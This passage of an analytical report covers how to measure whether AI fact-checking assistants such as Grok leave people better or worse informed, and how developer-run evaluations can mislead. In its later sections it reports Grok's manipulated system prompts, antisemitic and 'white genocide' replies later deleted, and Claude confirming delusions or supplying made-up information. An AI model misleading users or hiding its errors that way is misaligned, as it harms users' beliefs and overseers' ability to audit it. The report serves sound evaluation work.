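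For example, a post might collect 800 of its 1,000 retweets before a note appears. If the note halves the remaining 200, it prevents 100 retweets. The study of individual posts would report a 50% fall after the note, while a study of total retweets would have to detect a 10% fall, which is well inside Chuai and colleagues' margin of error. If only one misleading post in ten displays a note, and those posts are typical, total retweets of misleading posts fall by 1%.

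An evaluation of Grok could produce the same apparent contradiction. A reply may strongly affect the people who read it but hardly change the average user's beliefs, because most people saw the post before the reply appeared or never opened the replies. The average effect could also be larger than the effect on readers implies, if fear of being corrected stops people from posting false claims. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite evidence that notes lead some authors to delete false posts.

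### Launches, blocks and outages that evaluators could use

Researchers could have measured users' beliefs before and after X opened Grok to non-paying users in December 2024. Paying subscribers already had it, so they could have served as a comparison group. But subscribers probably follow the news differently from other users, and xAI can change Grok without notice, so subscribers' access may also have changed.

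Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) use a similar change in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search feature to people without accounts. Using browsing records from 45,386 American households, the researchers compared households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with households that had used Google's Gemini, which the change didn't affect. The newly eligible households used ChatGPT more afterwards. Their use of ordinary search engines didn't detectably change overall, but those that had searched relatively little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of 35.8%.

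Shi and colleagues also compared households by when they started using ChatGPT, and found that ordinary searches eventually fell by about 39%. This partly measures a different effect, since starting to use ChatGPT is a bigger change than gaining one feature. The February comparison is better evidence of cause and effect because OpenAI chose that date, whereas households chose when to start using ChatGPT, perhaps because their needs were changing.

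When everybody gets a feature on the same day, as with public tagging, researchers can still compare people it affects to different degrees. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) examines a change that made accounts' locations visible. It combines synthetic controls and difference-in-differences to compare accounts that had misrepresented their location with other accounts. Posts and replies from the accounts that had misrepresented their location fell by about 7%.

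For Grok, researchers could compare people who often read the replies under news posts before March 2025 with people who rarely did. The first group would have seen many more of Grok's answers. This comparison would miss any effect shared by both groups, such as a fall in the number of notes. Researchers would also need records of people's beliefs from before the launch.

A national block creates a clearer comparison, because people in neighbouring countries keep their access. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study software developers, and estimates that their productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. Some Italians probably got round the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, so the true effect may have been larger. A government ban also generates news about the assistant's faults. This might make people more sceptical, and researchers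 surveying them would mistake this for an effect of losing the assistant.

The timing of an outage is even less likely to depend on anything about users, but most outages are too short to change how much people know about the news, except perhaps about a story that breaks during the outage. They could still show what people do when they can't ask an assistant, if the alternatives still work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) mentions a Cloudflare failure in November 2025 that disrupted ChatGPT along with other services around the world. If such a failure also takes down news sites, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of losing the assistant.

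When a launch reaches some countries late, researchers have more time to measure its effects. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a petition website that launched a built-in AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada in 2023, with Australia as the comparison group. The tool changed how people wrote petitions but didn't improve the petitions' results. An assistant could likewise change what people read and post on a platform without changing what they believe.

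Evaluators have limited time to study a late launch. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a figure of 229 countries with the feature by 2025, which leaves few places without it for comparison. An evaluator who starts planning after a launch will probably find that nobody measured beliefs beforehand, and people can't reliably report months later how likely they once thought a claim was.

### A survey panel that starts before the launch

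All these cases lack a regular record of what people believe. A standing panel would supply one by testing the same people every month in many countries, whether or not a launch was due. Such a panel could be used to study Meta's test on Threads, where users in five countries can tag its assistant in public. If Meta extends the feature to more countries in stages, each extension will have a known date, and the countries still waiting can serve as a comparison.

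Researchers would recruit Threads users and non-users in each country and record how much they used Threads before anyone got the feature. Each month, panel members would rate how likely each of 20 recent claims is to be true. Most of the claims should be the same in every country, so that monthly changes in difficulty cancel out when researchers compare countries. A few local claims would show whether the assistant does worse on news that gets little international coverage.

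Non-users provide a second comparison. Suppose that after a launch, Brier scores and discernment both improve among Threads users, and that on a simple accuracy measure the average changes are these:

| Change in claims judged correctly | Threads users | Non-users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that got the assistant | +3 points | +1 point | +2 points |
| Countries still waiting | +2 points | +1 point | +1 point |

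The estimated effect is 2 − 1, or 1 point. Subtracting the non-users' change removes the influence of national events that affect everybody, such as an election. Subtracting the difference in the waiting countries removes that of anything else that changed for Threads users everywhere, such as a new feed algorithm. If users pass on what they learn to friends who don't use Threads, this calculation understates the assistant's effect, so the researchers should also report the comparison of users alone.

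Researchers should compare countries where the assistant has just launched only with countries that don't have it yet. If an assistant's effect grows over time, scores in countries that got it earlier will still be changing because of it, and using them as a comparison would subtract part of the effect from the estimate. Researchers should also run the whole analysis on placebo dates, and register the main outcome and the length of the study before the first launch.

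The number of countries limits what such a study can detect. Suppose that the change in each country's score typically varies by about 1 point for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. With five launch countries and five waiting ones, the standard error from this source alone is:

√(1²/5 + 1²/5) ≈ 0.63 points

A study usually has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is about 1.8 points. As in an experiment that randomises regions, surveying more people in each country would hardly help. With 20 countries in each group, the detectable effect falls to about 0.9 points. Using several months of scores from before and after the launch would also help if the unrelated changes were short-lived.

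Because a whole country gets the assistant at once, this design would also capture effects on bystanders and any loss of human corrections, which experiments on individual users mostly miss. Users still see replies from other countries, especially those that share their language, so a launch in Portugal would be a poor test if Brazilians already had the feature.

Grok is already too widely available for a new panel to measure the effects of its original launch. The panel could still measure the effects of a block, a long outage or a major redesign. X would probably release a redesign everywhere at once, so the panel would need users of another platform as a comparison group.

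## Combining the estimates into one net figure

Audits, survey experiments and rollout studies each measure only part of an assistant's effect, so the evaluator has to add the parts up. A figure from one study can sound decisive but leave the net effect unclear. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test by the startup Oumi, which ran 4,326 searches based on a standard benchmark and found AI Overviews correct 91% of the time. At Google's scale, that still means millions of wrong answers an hour. But the test didn't measure whether users would have found better answers elsewhere.

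### The formula

For each route by which the assistant changes beliefs, the evaluator multiplies the number of exposures by the average change in accuracy and by the weight of the claim. The evaluator then subtracts what the displaced corrections would have achieved:

Net effect = Σ (n × Δ × w) − Σ (m × δ × w)

Here n is the number of exposures through one route, such as views of public replies, and Δ is the average change in the share of people who hold the right belief, including any harm from wrong answers. The weight w reflects how much the claim matters. In the second sum, m is the number of times people would have seen a human correction that no longer exists, and δ is the change each viewing would have caused. Calculating these sums separately for different kinds of claim is safer, because multiplying overall averages gives the wrong result if the most-viewed replies are unusually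 accurate or inaccurate.

Jennifer Allen and colleagues used the same approach to study vaccine stories on Facebook. According to CIDRAP's news report *Study*, they ran surveys to measure how the headlines of 130 stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links and weighted each link by its views. False claims lowered intentions by about 1.5 percentage points among people who saw them. But links that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 8.7 million views among 233 million US users, or 0.037 views per user. Multiplying 0.037 by 1.5 gives about 0.06 points per user, close to the published figure of 0.05. Unflagged stories that made vaccines look dangerous were less persuasive per view, but people saw them so often that the predicted loss was 2.28 points per user. Both predictions assume that effects measured in a survey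 carry over to a real feed.

### An invented example

Suppose users make 100,000 requests to a public assistant in a week, each reply gets 300 views from bystanders, and all claims have equal weight. Suppose also that the assistant has discouraged volunteers from writing 50 notes that the platform would have displayed that week, each to 500,000 viewers.

| | Exposures | Change per exposure | Correct beliefs gained or lost |
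|---|---|---|---|
| Askers | 100,000 | +10 points | +10,000 |
| Bystanders | 30,000,000 | +1 point | +300,000 |
| Viewers of the 50 lost notes | 25,000,000 | −2 points | −500,000 |
| **Net effect** | | | **−190,000** |

If the assistant displaces only 20 notes, the loss is 200,000 and the net effect is +110,000. The assistant's answers are the same in both cases, so an evaluator couldn't determine whether the assistant does more good than harm even from a perfect audit of its answers. Askers are the easiest people to study, but the effect on them is too small to change the sign of the net figure in either case.

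With the effects assumed here, one note produces as many correct beliefs as about 3,200 Grok answers, because everyone who sees the post also sees the note. Comparing the number of answers with the number of notes can therefore mislead. Wack and Warren counted about thirty Grok answers for every post with a displayed note, but thirty answers would produce 93 correct beliefs, compared with 10,000 from one note.

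The example leaves out two effects that could matter. If a million regular users each judge 50 claims a week without help, and relying on the assistant has lowered their accuracy on those claims by 0.1 percentage points, the loss is 50,000 correct judgments a week. There could also be a gain, because fear of being corrected might stop somebody from posting a falsehood. If a million people would have seen the post and 2% of them would have believed it, preventing it avoids 20,000 false beliefs.

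### Reporting the uncertainty

The number of lost notes is the least certain input, because nobody can count notes that volunteers never wrote. Bobek and colleagues found that 7,745 of the 69,157 posts on which users had called Grok, or 11%, overlapped with Community Notes. The loss could be larger than that overlap, since volunteers who give up stop writing notes on other posts too. Losing even a few volunteers could remove many notes, because the top 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues.

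X's rules somewhat limit where Grok can displace human notes. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none of them, so when Grok correctly confirms a post, it usually has no visible human confirmation to displace. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. The evaluator can therefore calculate the effects on true and false claims separately and assign most of the displacement to the false ones.

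Britain's finance ministry has long experience of adding up uncertain costs and benefits. In HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the advice is to give a central estimate and a range for each important quantity, and to explain the assumptions behind them. In the invented example, the central estimates might be the effects in the table above and a loss of 30 notes, which gives a net effect of +10,000. Changing one input at a time then shows which one matters most:

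| Input | Plausible range | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change for askers | +5 to +15 points | +5,000 to +15,000 |
| Change per bystander view | +0.5 to +1.5 points | −140,000 to +160,000 |
| Notes lost | 60 to 0 | −290,000 to +310,000 |

Another experiment on askers would do little to settle the question, while a better study of volunteers could settle it.

Reporting the break-even point, which HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) calls a switching value, also helps. Askers and bystanders together gain 310,000 correct beliefs and each lost note reduces the total by 10,000, so the net effect is zero at 31 lost notes. Someone who can't say how many notes have been lost may still be confident that the number is well below or well above 31.

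The net effect ranges from −445,000, if every input takes its worst value, to +465,000, if every input takes its best. Reporting these bounds instead of a point estimate follows the economist Charles Manski, who has long studied what researchers can conclude from weak assumptions. According to Manski (2026), the basic difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy.

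Even with bounds this wide, the assistant helps if it displaces 15 notes or fewer and does harm if it displaces 47 or more, whatever values the other inputs take within their ranges. Between those numbers, the sign of the net effect depends on the other inputs.

The worst values probably won't all occur together. A Monte Carlo analysis allows for this by drawing thousands of random combinations of values from their ranges and calculating how often the net effect is positive. HM Treasury suggests it for costly and risky proposals. But the evaluator has to guess how likely each value is, and a result such as "63% likely to be beneficial" can look more reliable than those guesses.

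Double counting can also change the sign of the net effect. The 30 million views in the example include repeat views by the same people. If each bystander sees the same correction twice and learns nothing the second time, the gain to bystanders falls to 150,000, and the net effect with 20 lost notes falls from +110,000 to −40,000. Some people would also have seen both a reply and a note. Wack and Warren found that the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Losing the note makes no difference to a reader whom Grok's reply had already convinced by then.

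Estimates from different studies can overlap in the same way. Suppose the effect on askers comes from an experiment in which people without the assistant could search the web. The comparison already includes what they learned by searching, so subtracting the value of lost visits to Wikipedia would count the same loss twice.

### What an average hides

Suppose the net gain of 110,000 already accounts for 1,000 people who now wrongly believe that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol. With equal weights, their mistakes reduce the total by only 1,000. If each one counted as much as 111 ordinary mistakes, the net effect would be zero. An evaluator can publish this break-even weight and let readers decide whether a dangerous belief about medicine is 111 times as bad as a mistaken belief about a football transfer.

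Rare errors are also hard to find. If an assistant makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 answers, an audit of 500 random answers has about a 5% chance of including one. But at 100,000 requests a week, the assistant would make about ten such mistakes. HM Treasury warns that confidence intervals often miss extreme outcomes like these. Auditors should therefore draw extra samples from topics such as medicine, elections and emergencies.

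An average can also be positive while one group becomes much less accurate. If 90% of users gain 2 points of accuracy and the other 10% lose 10 points, the average gain is 0.8 points. That 10% might all speak the same language. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models perform substantially worse in languages with little training data, and more than half of the prompts to Grok in one large sample weren't in English. In an experiment, Republicans and Democrats also responded differently to Grok's fact-checks. Evaluators should therefore publish the result for each large language group and each party alongside the net figure.

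### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

Suppose that five friends look up the same claim, that each has a 90% chance of finding the right answer, and that they then go with the majority. If their sources make mistakes independently, at least three of the five are wrong with this probability:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

If all five friends ask the same assistant and get the same answer, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, almost twelve times as often as when their errors are independent. A net figure based on what individuals believe straight after reading an answer would miss the difference, because each friend is right 90% of the time in both cases before they talk to one another.

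If a platform's million users are each wrong about one claim in ten, independent errors would leave about 100,000 people wrong about each claim and 900,000 able to correct them, while shared errors would leave everyone wrong about the same tenth of the claims and nobody wrong about the rest. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory behind this worry, in which a shared system can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

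Using several assistants helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

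*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of forecasting agents running the same model. The formula for people in the same community also applies to these agents, so ten of them provide about as much information as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or 1.4, independent agents.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These figures probably overstate how similar the models' reasoning is, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Three people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no reasoning.

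The assistant should also be compared with the same platform without it, where people's errors aren't independent either. A viral false post already misleads many people at once, and an assistant that corrects it reduces shared errors. A company can also fix an assistant's mistake for everyone, which it can't do for a million separate misunderstandings. To measure whether the assistant adds more shared errors than it removes, an evaluator could report the share of claims that most people get wrong with and without it.

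### Effects on the supply of knowledge

An assistant that improves accuracy today may reduce it later if it leads people to write fewer articles, notes and answers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this possibility mathematically. In the model, people who look into a question learn something for their own decision and add a little to what their community knows. When AI gives them accurate personal advice, they make less effort. Their decisions improve at first, but the shared knowledge they also need to make good decisions shrinks.

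In the model, long-run welfare first rises and then falls as the AI becomes more accurate. Shared knowledge can disappear if the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. By contrast, better pooling of what people have learned always raises welfare.

An assistant like Grok gives people a reason not to investigate a post, but it also brings public evidence to readers who would never have looked for it. We therefore can't use the model to predict whether Grok's long-run effect is positive or negative. Volunteers write Community Notes mostly to inform other people, so getting an answer for themselves may not remove their reason for writing.

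Critics have questioned the prediction that shared knowledge will collapse. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that collapse is unlikely where curiosity, professional norms or institutional duties keep people working. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and gives everyone the same preferences. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves show that if AI can produce some new knowledge without people, shared knowledge settles at a low level instead of vanishing. AI seems more able to do this in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in news, where somebody has to find out what happened.

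The best evidence that AI changes what people contribute comes from Stack Overflow, the programmers' question site. Han and colleagues studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions made up 33% of the total on average before ChatGPT's release and about 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The total was shrinking, so these shares don't show that the number of advanced questions rose.

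Easy questions declined mostly in topics that already had plenty of material, where one more answer adds least. If volunteers on X behave similarly, they may stop debunking old rumours but keep working on new ones, which are harder for assistants. But newcomers may learn by working on easy cases, and if so, there would be fewer experienced volunteers later.

The case for optimism is that easily obtained answers reach people who would otherwise get none. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, separate this benefit from the harm. They assume that AI gets worse as more people use it, because developers train new models on the output of old ones. With their illustrative values and mild deterioration, AI raises welfare by 1.6 units on a task nobody would otherwise do, but by only 0.1 on a task people would have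 done themselves. If the deterioration were 50% stronger, the 0.1 gain would become a loss of 0.1.

Most requests to Grok seem to be for checks that nobody would otherwise have done. Volunteers wrote no note on most of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, including 89.6% of those that Grok judged true. There is also little sign yet of the assumed deterioration, at least in Google's case. In Oumi's test, the accuracy of AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91% after Google upgraded the underlying model. The danger is greater for the few widely seen posts that volunteers would have checked.

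One global assistant may also be a poor substitute for many specialised sources. In a separate model, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that replacing specialised local systems for pooling knowledge with a single global one worsens learning about at least one topic. A platform's users could become better informed on average but worse informed about, say, one country's local politics.

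The net figure should be reported as a series over time to include slow effects like these. In the example with 20 lost notes, the assistant produces 110,000 extra correct beliefs a week. If the number of notes lost each week grows by one every month, the gain reaches zero after 11 months. A six-week study would show a clear benefit but not the decline.

### Whether to calculate a single number

Some people would prefer not to calculate a net figure. The total depends on weights that no experiment can supply. A gain for one group doesn't compensate another group that has lost. The inputs also come from studies of different people, products and years. And a company with a favourable total will probably quote it without the caveats.

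Manski makes a related criticism of economists who recommend a best policy as if they knew enough to identify it. He calls this "incredible certitude". Among other harms, it hides the value of further research. HM Treasury raised a similar concern about the ratio of benefits to costs when it announced the new *Green Book*. It said that officials must not use the ratio as a "crude pass/fail test" and that "one headline number" should not guide ministers, but it still expects officials to calculate the ratio.

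Decisions about the assistant imply a net judgement whether or not anyone writes it down. A platform that keeps its assistant in order to inform users is acting as if the gains outweigh the losses. Leaving out displacement because nobody can measure it well amounts to assuming that the loss is zero. In the example with 50 lost notes, that assumption changes the net figure from −190,000 to +310,000. If the evaluator publishes the whole calculation, a critic can replace the zero with another number and see how the net figure changes.

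This reply seems right, but it doesn't justify a single number. A platform deciding whether to keep an assistant needs to know whether the net effect is positive, and bounds are enough for that if they lie entirely on one side of zero. If they don't, the evaluator should say that the evidence doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative. A platform that has to act anyway can compare the most it could lose with each choice. In the example, keeping the assistant risks a loss of up to 445,000 correct beliefs a week, and removing it risks forgoing a gain of up to 465,000. These figures are too close to give much reason to prefer either choice. The platform would do better to keep the assistant in some regions, withdraw it from others chosen at random, and count the notes.

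## When the developer runs the evaluation

Only X can run an experiment that turns Grok off in randomly chosen regions and leaves it on in the others. But the company behind X also owns Grok, writes its instructions, holds the records and decides whether anyone outside sees the results. Google and Meta are in the same position with their own assistants.

The best reasons to let a developer do the work anyway are scale and access. A large platform can easily study the hundreds of thousands of people needed to detect a small average effect, but most universities can't. The company can check its logs to see which answers it showed each user, and its engineers know which version of the model was running. When companies objected that Full Fact had tested the wrong versions of their products, outsiders had no easy way to check how much the versions differed. A developer also has a reason of its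 own to want accurate results, because it can't fix an assistant without knowing how the assistant misleads people.

A developer's evaluation of its own assistant can mislead even if nobody fakes data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that industries from tobacco to soft drinks have distorted science largely by choosing what to study, fund and publish. Technology companies are even harder to check, because they also control most of the data on how their products affect people.

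A huge sample doesn't help with this problem, because it reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a company tests 500,000 people in each group and an outside team tests 2,000, on a claim that about 60% of people judge correctly. The standard error of the difference between groups is about 0.1 points for the company and 1.5 points for the outside team. If the company's choices have shifted its estimate by 2 points, its result will usually be further from the truth than the outside team's. If they have shifted it by only half a point, the company's result will usually be closer. Readers therefore have to judge how much bias the company's control of the study could have introduced.

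### Meta's 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US election, Meta (then called Facebook) began a project with outside academics that tried to combine the company's access with the academics' independent judgement. Facebook (2020) promised that the team would register its plans in advance and publish in open-access journals, so that people could check that it "didn't hide any of the results". According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over the text. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

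Meta also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* after he had attended more than 500 hours of meetings. Wagner considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he didn't think other companies should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission".

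The academics never had individual users' raw data on their own computers. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. They could test changes such as switching off Facebook for a few weeks, but Meta wouldn't let them invent new features that might reduce polarisation. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

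Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments on the platform first, which they had told Wagner were probably the least likely to show large effects. The recommendation could have been innocent, because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal. When the first four papers came out in July 2023, many headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, went further and presented the papers as part of a growing body of evidence that the platforms' key features alone do little harm. Both Wagner and the journal *Science* objected to his interpretation.

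Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner's account supports this for the choice of methods and the writing, but not for the choice of what to test or which data to use.

The project was also slow. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists further papers from May and December 2024. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) released another the following May, more than four years after the election. An assistant would probably have changed many times in that time.

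In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They reported that the usual algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. The most serious problem emerged after publication, when Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from early November.

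The two studies define untrustworthy content differently, so any correction is rough. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the newest-first feed, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than that feed, instead of 41% less. If the changes applied only from 3 November, a little over half of the experiment, the difference would have been about 32%.

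Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers couldn't tell from this that the system had changed partway through the study. Meta had a good reason to act after the election, and nothing here shows that it was trying to influence the study. The researchers had also registered their analysis plan in advance, but that couldn't prevent Meta from changing its product.

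### Unannounced changes to Grok

An assistant is even easier to change than a feed, because a few sentences in its system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation, can alter its answers. In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said that an employee had added the line without asking for approval, and removed it after users noticed it in the prompt, which was public (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). A belief study run that week would have tested an assistant instructed to ignore some unfavourable evidence about its owner.

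After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May, xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its prompts so the public could comment on every change. SpaceDaily reports that Grok began deleting the replies after a backlash. An auditor who collected answers a week later would therefore have missed some of the worst ones.

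The published prompts soon proved incomplete. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a July 2025 change to them, which added an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Grok then produced a series of antisemitic posts. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, read the public record and guessed that this instruction and an adjacent one were responsible. But xAI blamed different instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and Willison found that the quoted instruction had never appeared in the published prompts. He concluded that xAI should update the public record automatically whenever it changes a prompt, instead of relying on staff to do it by hand.

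Records can also become unreliable unintentionally. Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, publicly logs the corrections readers suggest and whether the system accepts them. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) compared the log with an earlier copy made by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism and found that many edits once marked as accepted now appeared as rejected. For example, the copy showed all ten launch-week edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales as approved, but the live site listed nine as rejected, even though the article seemed to include the changes.

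The likely cause was a mass rewrite in March 2026 that broke the links between the edits and the passages they referred to. Anyone who used the current log to calculate how often Grokipedia accepts corrections would get too low a figure. DiResta and Robertson also found no decisions on suggested edits after late April, and the live feed that the Tow Center had copied no longer worked. They could find all this out only because other people had saved copies of the site.

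X controls both Grok and its human alternative, Community Notes. In February 2025, Musk said he would "fix" Community Notes after notes contradicted claims about Ukraine's president that he and Trump had repeated, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025). If X made notes slower or rarer during an evaluation, Grok would look better by comparison without improving. Evaluators therefore need a record of changes to both.

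### How accurate data can give a flattering result

A company can also choose a favorable measure instead of changing its product. When X tested whether Community Notes reduce the spread of misleading posts, it counted only engagement after a note had appeared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that most of the sharing had happened by then. An assistant's developer could similarly test only people who had just read an answer. Readers can spot this by checking whether a study starts measuring when the false claim begins to spread or only once the note or answer appears.

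The standard of proof can also vary between studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta's researchers accepted results with p-values below 0.1 as evidence that the platform benefits well-being. In the 2020 project, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. A correction for testing many outcomes raised the p-value to 0.076, and the paper treated the result as not significant. A company's benefits can therefore look better established than its harms if studies of each use different rules, which applying one rule to every result would prevent. The difference isn't evidence that Meta chose a strict rule to hide an effect, because the correction was reasonable and the outside academics had control over the analysis.

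A developer's choice of topic is harder to criticize, because each study can be sound. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. Papers with ties to technology companies were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. The companies may have steered researchers away from their products, or they may have funded people who already studied users. A developer could similarly test its assistant on settled science and leave out breaking news. Comparing the study's questions with a random sample of real requests would reveal the omission.

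Stopping an evaluation early can make a chance result look like a real effect. If an assistant has no effect, but the company checks its results at ten equally spaced points and plans to stop as soon as it sees a statistically significant benefit, it has roughly a 10% chance of finding one, instead of the 2.5% it would have with a single test at the end. Stopping early can also miss harms that develop slowly, such as a loss of volunteers. An unexplained end date or a sample that doesn't match the plan is a warning sign.

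If a company runs 20 independent studies of a useless assistant, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant benefit, and the company can publish that one without misreporting anything. Unpublished studies leave almost no trace, so most evidence of such selection comes from leaks. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children using its virtual reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they know of no published Facebook research on failed measures against hate speech, though the company has presumably tried some that failed.

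### What Anthropic measured

Developers sometimes publish unflattering results. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for "reality distortion potential", the potential to leave a user with false beliefs. A severe rating meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information.

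About one conversation in 1,300 received a severe rating. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. The researchers consider this a likely minimum, because people who act on a false belief may not come back to tell the chatbot.

The study didn't measure the accuracy of users' beliefs, because nobody asked users what they believed before or after the conversation or compared them with people who hadn't used Claude. It also counted distortions but not corrections, so it can't show whether Claude leaves people better informed on balance. A Claude model did the rating, and it could have missed errors that it would have made itself. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a severe case as moderate would count as agreement.

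Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A developer that used approval to measure how well its assistant informs people could therefore reward some of the conversations that mislead them.

Anthropic had a commercial reason not to publish that finding, which makes it more believable. The low rate of severe cases is more convenient for the company, so it deserves a closer check, but outsiders can't easily do one because the conversations are private.

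### Safeguards and how they can fail

It helps to collect the main data without the company. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) studied why most people use Google and few use Microsoft's Bing. They recorded the searches of 2,354 people with their own browser extension. Microsoft also gave them Bing's search logs, which they used to estimate how much Bing would improve with more data. They describe this estimate as more speculative than the rest, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the company's records.

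The paper also discloses that three of its five authors had worked at Microsoft Research and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google. The results were mixed for Microsoft. A third of the Google users who accepted a payment to try Bing chose to keep it, but judging from the logs, giving Bing Google's data would barely change its market share. The study measured choices rather than factual beliefs, but a study of an assistant could divide the work in the same way.

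Such openness seems uncommon. Of the 295 papers that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined, 49% had industry ties recent enough that the journals required disclosure, but only 20% mentioned any such tie. Their definition of a tie is broad and includes co-writing a paper with a company employee. A tie doesn't make a result wrong, and disclosing it helps readers decide what to check but doesn't correct a biased design.

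Public preregistration makes it harder to change the main outcome after seeing the results. The registry for the search study holds both the 25 January 2024 version of *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) and its 27 February revision, so anyone can compare them. But a company can try several designs in private and register the one that worked best. Even a registered report, which a journal agrees to publish before it sees the results, doesn't prevent this if the company has already looked at the data. An evaluator can largely prevent it by testing people on claims from news that hasn't happened yet, because the company can't try its designs on those claims in advance.

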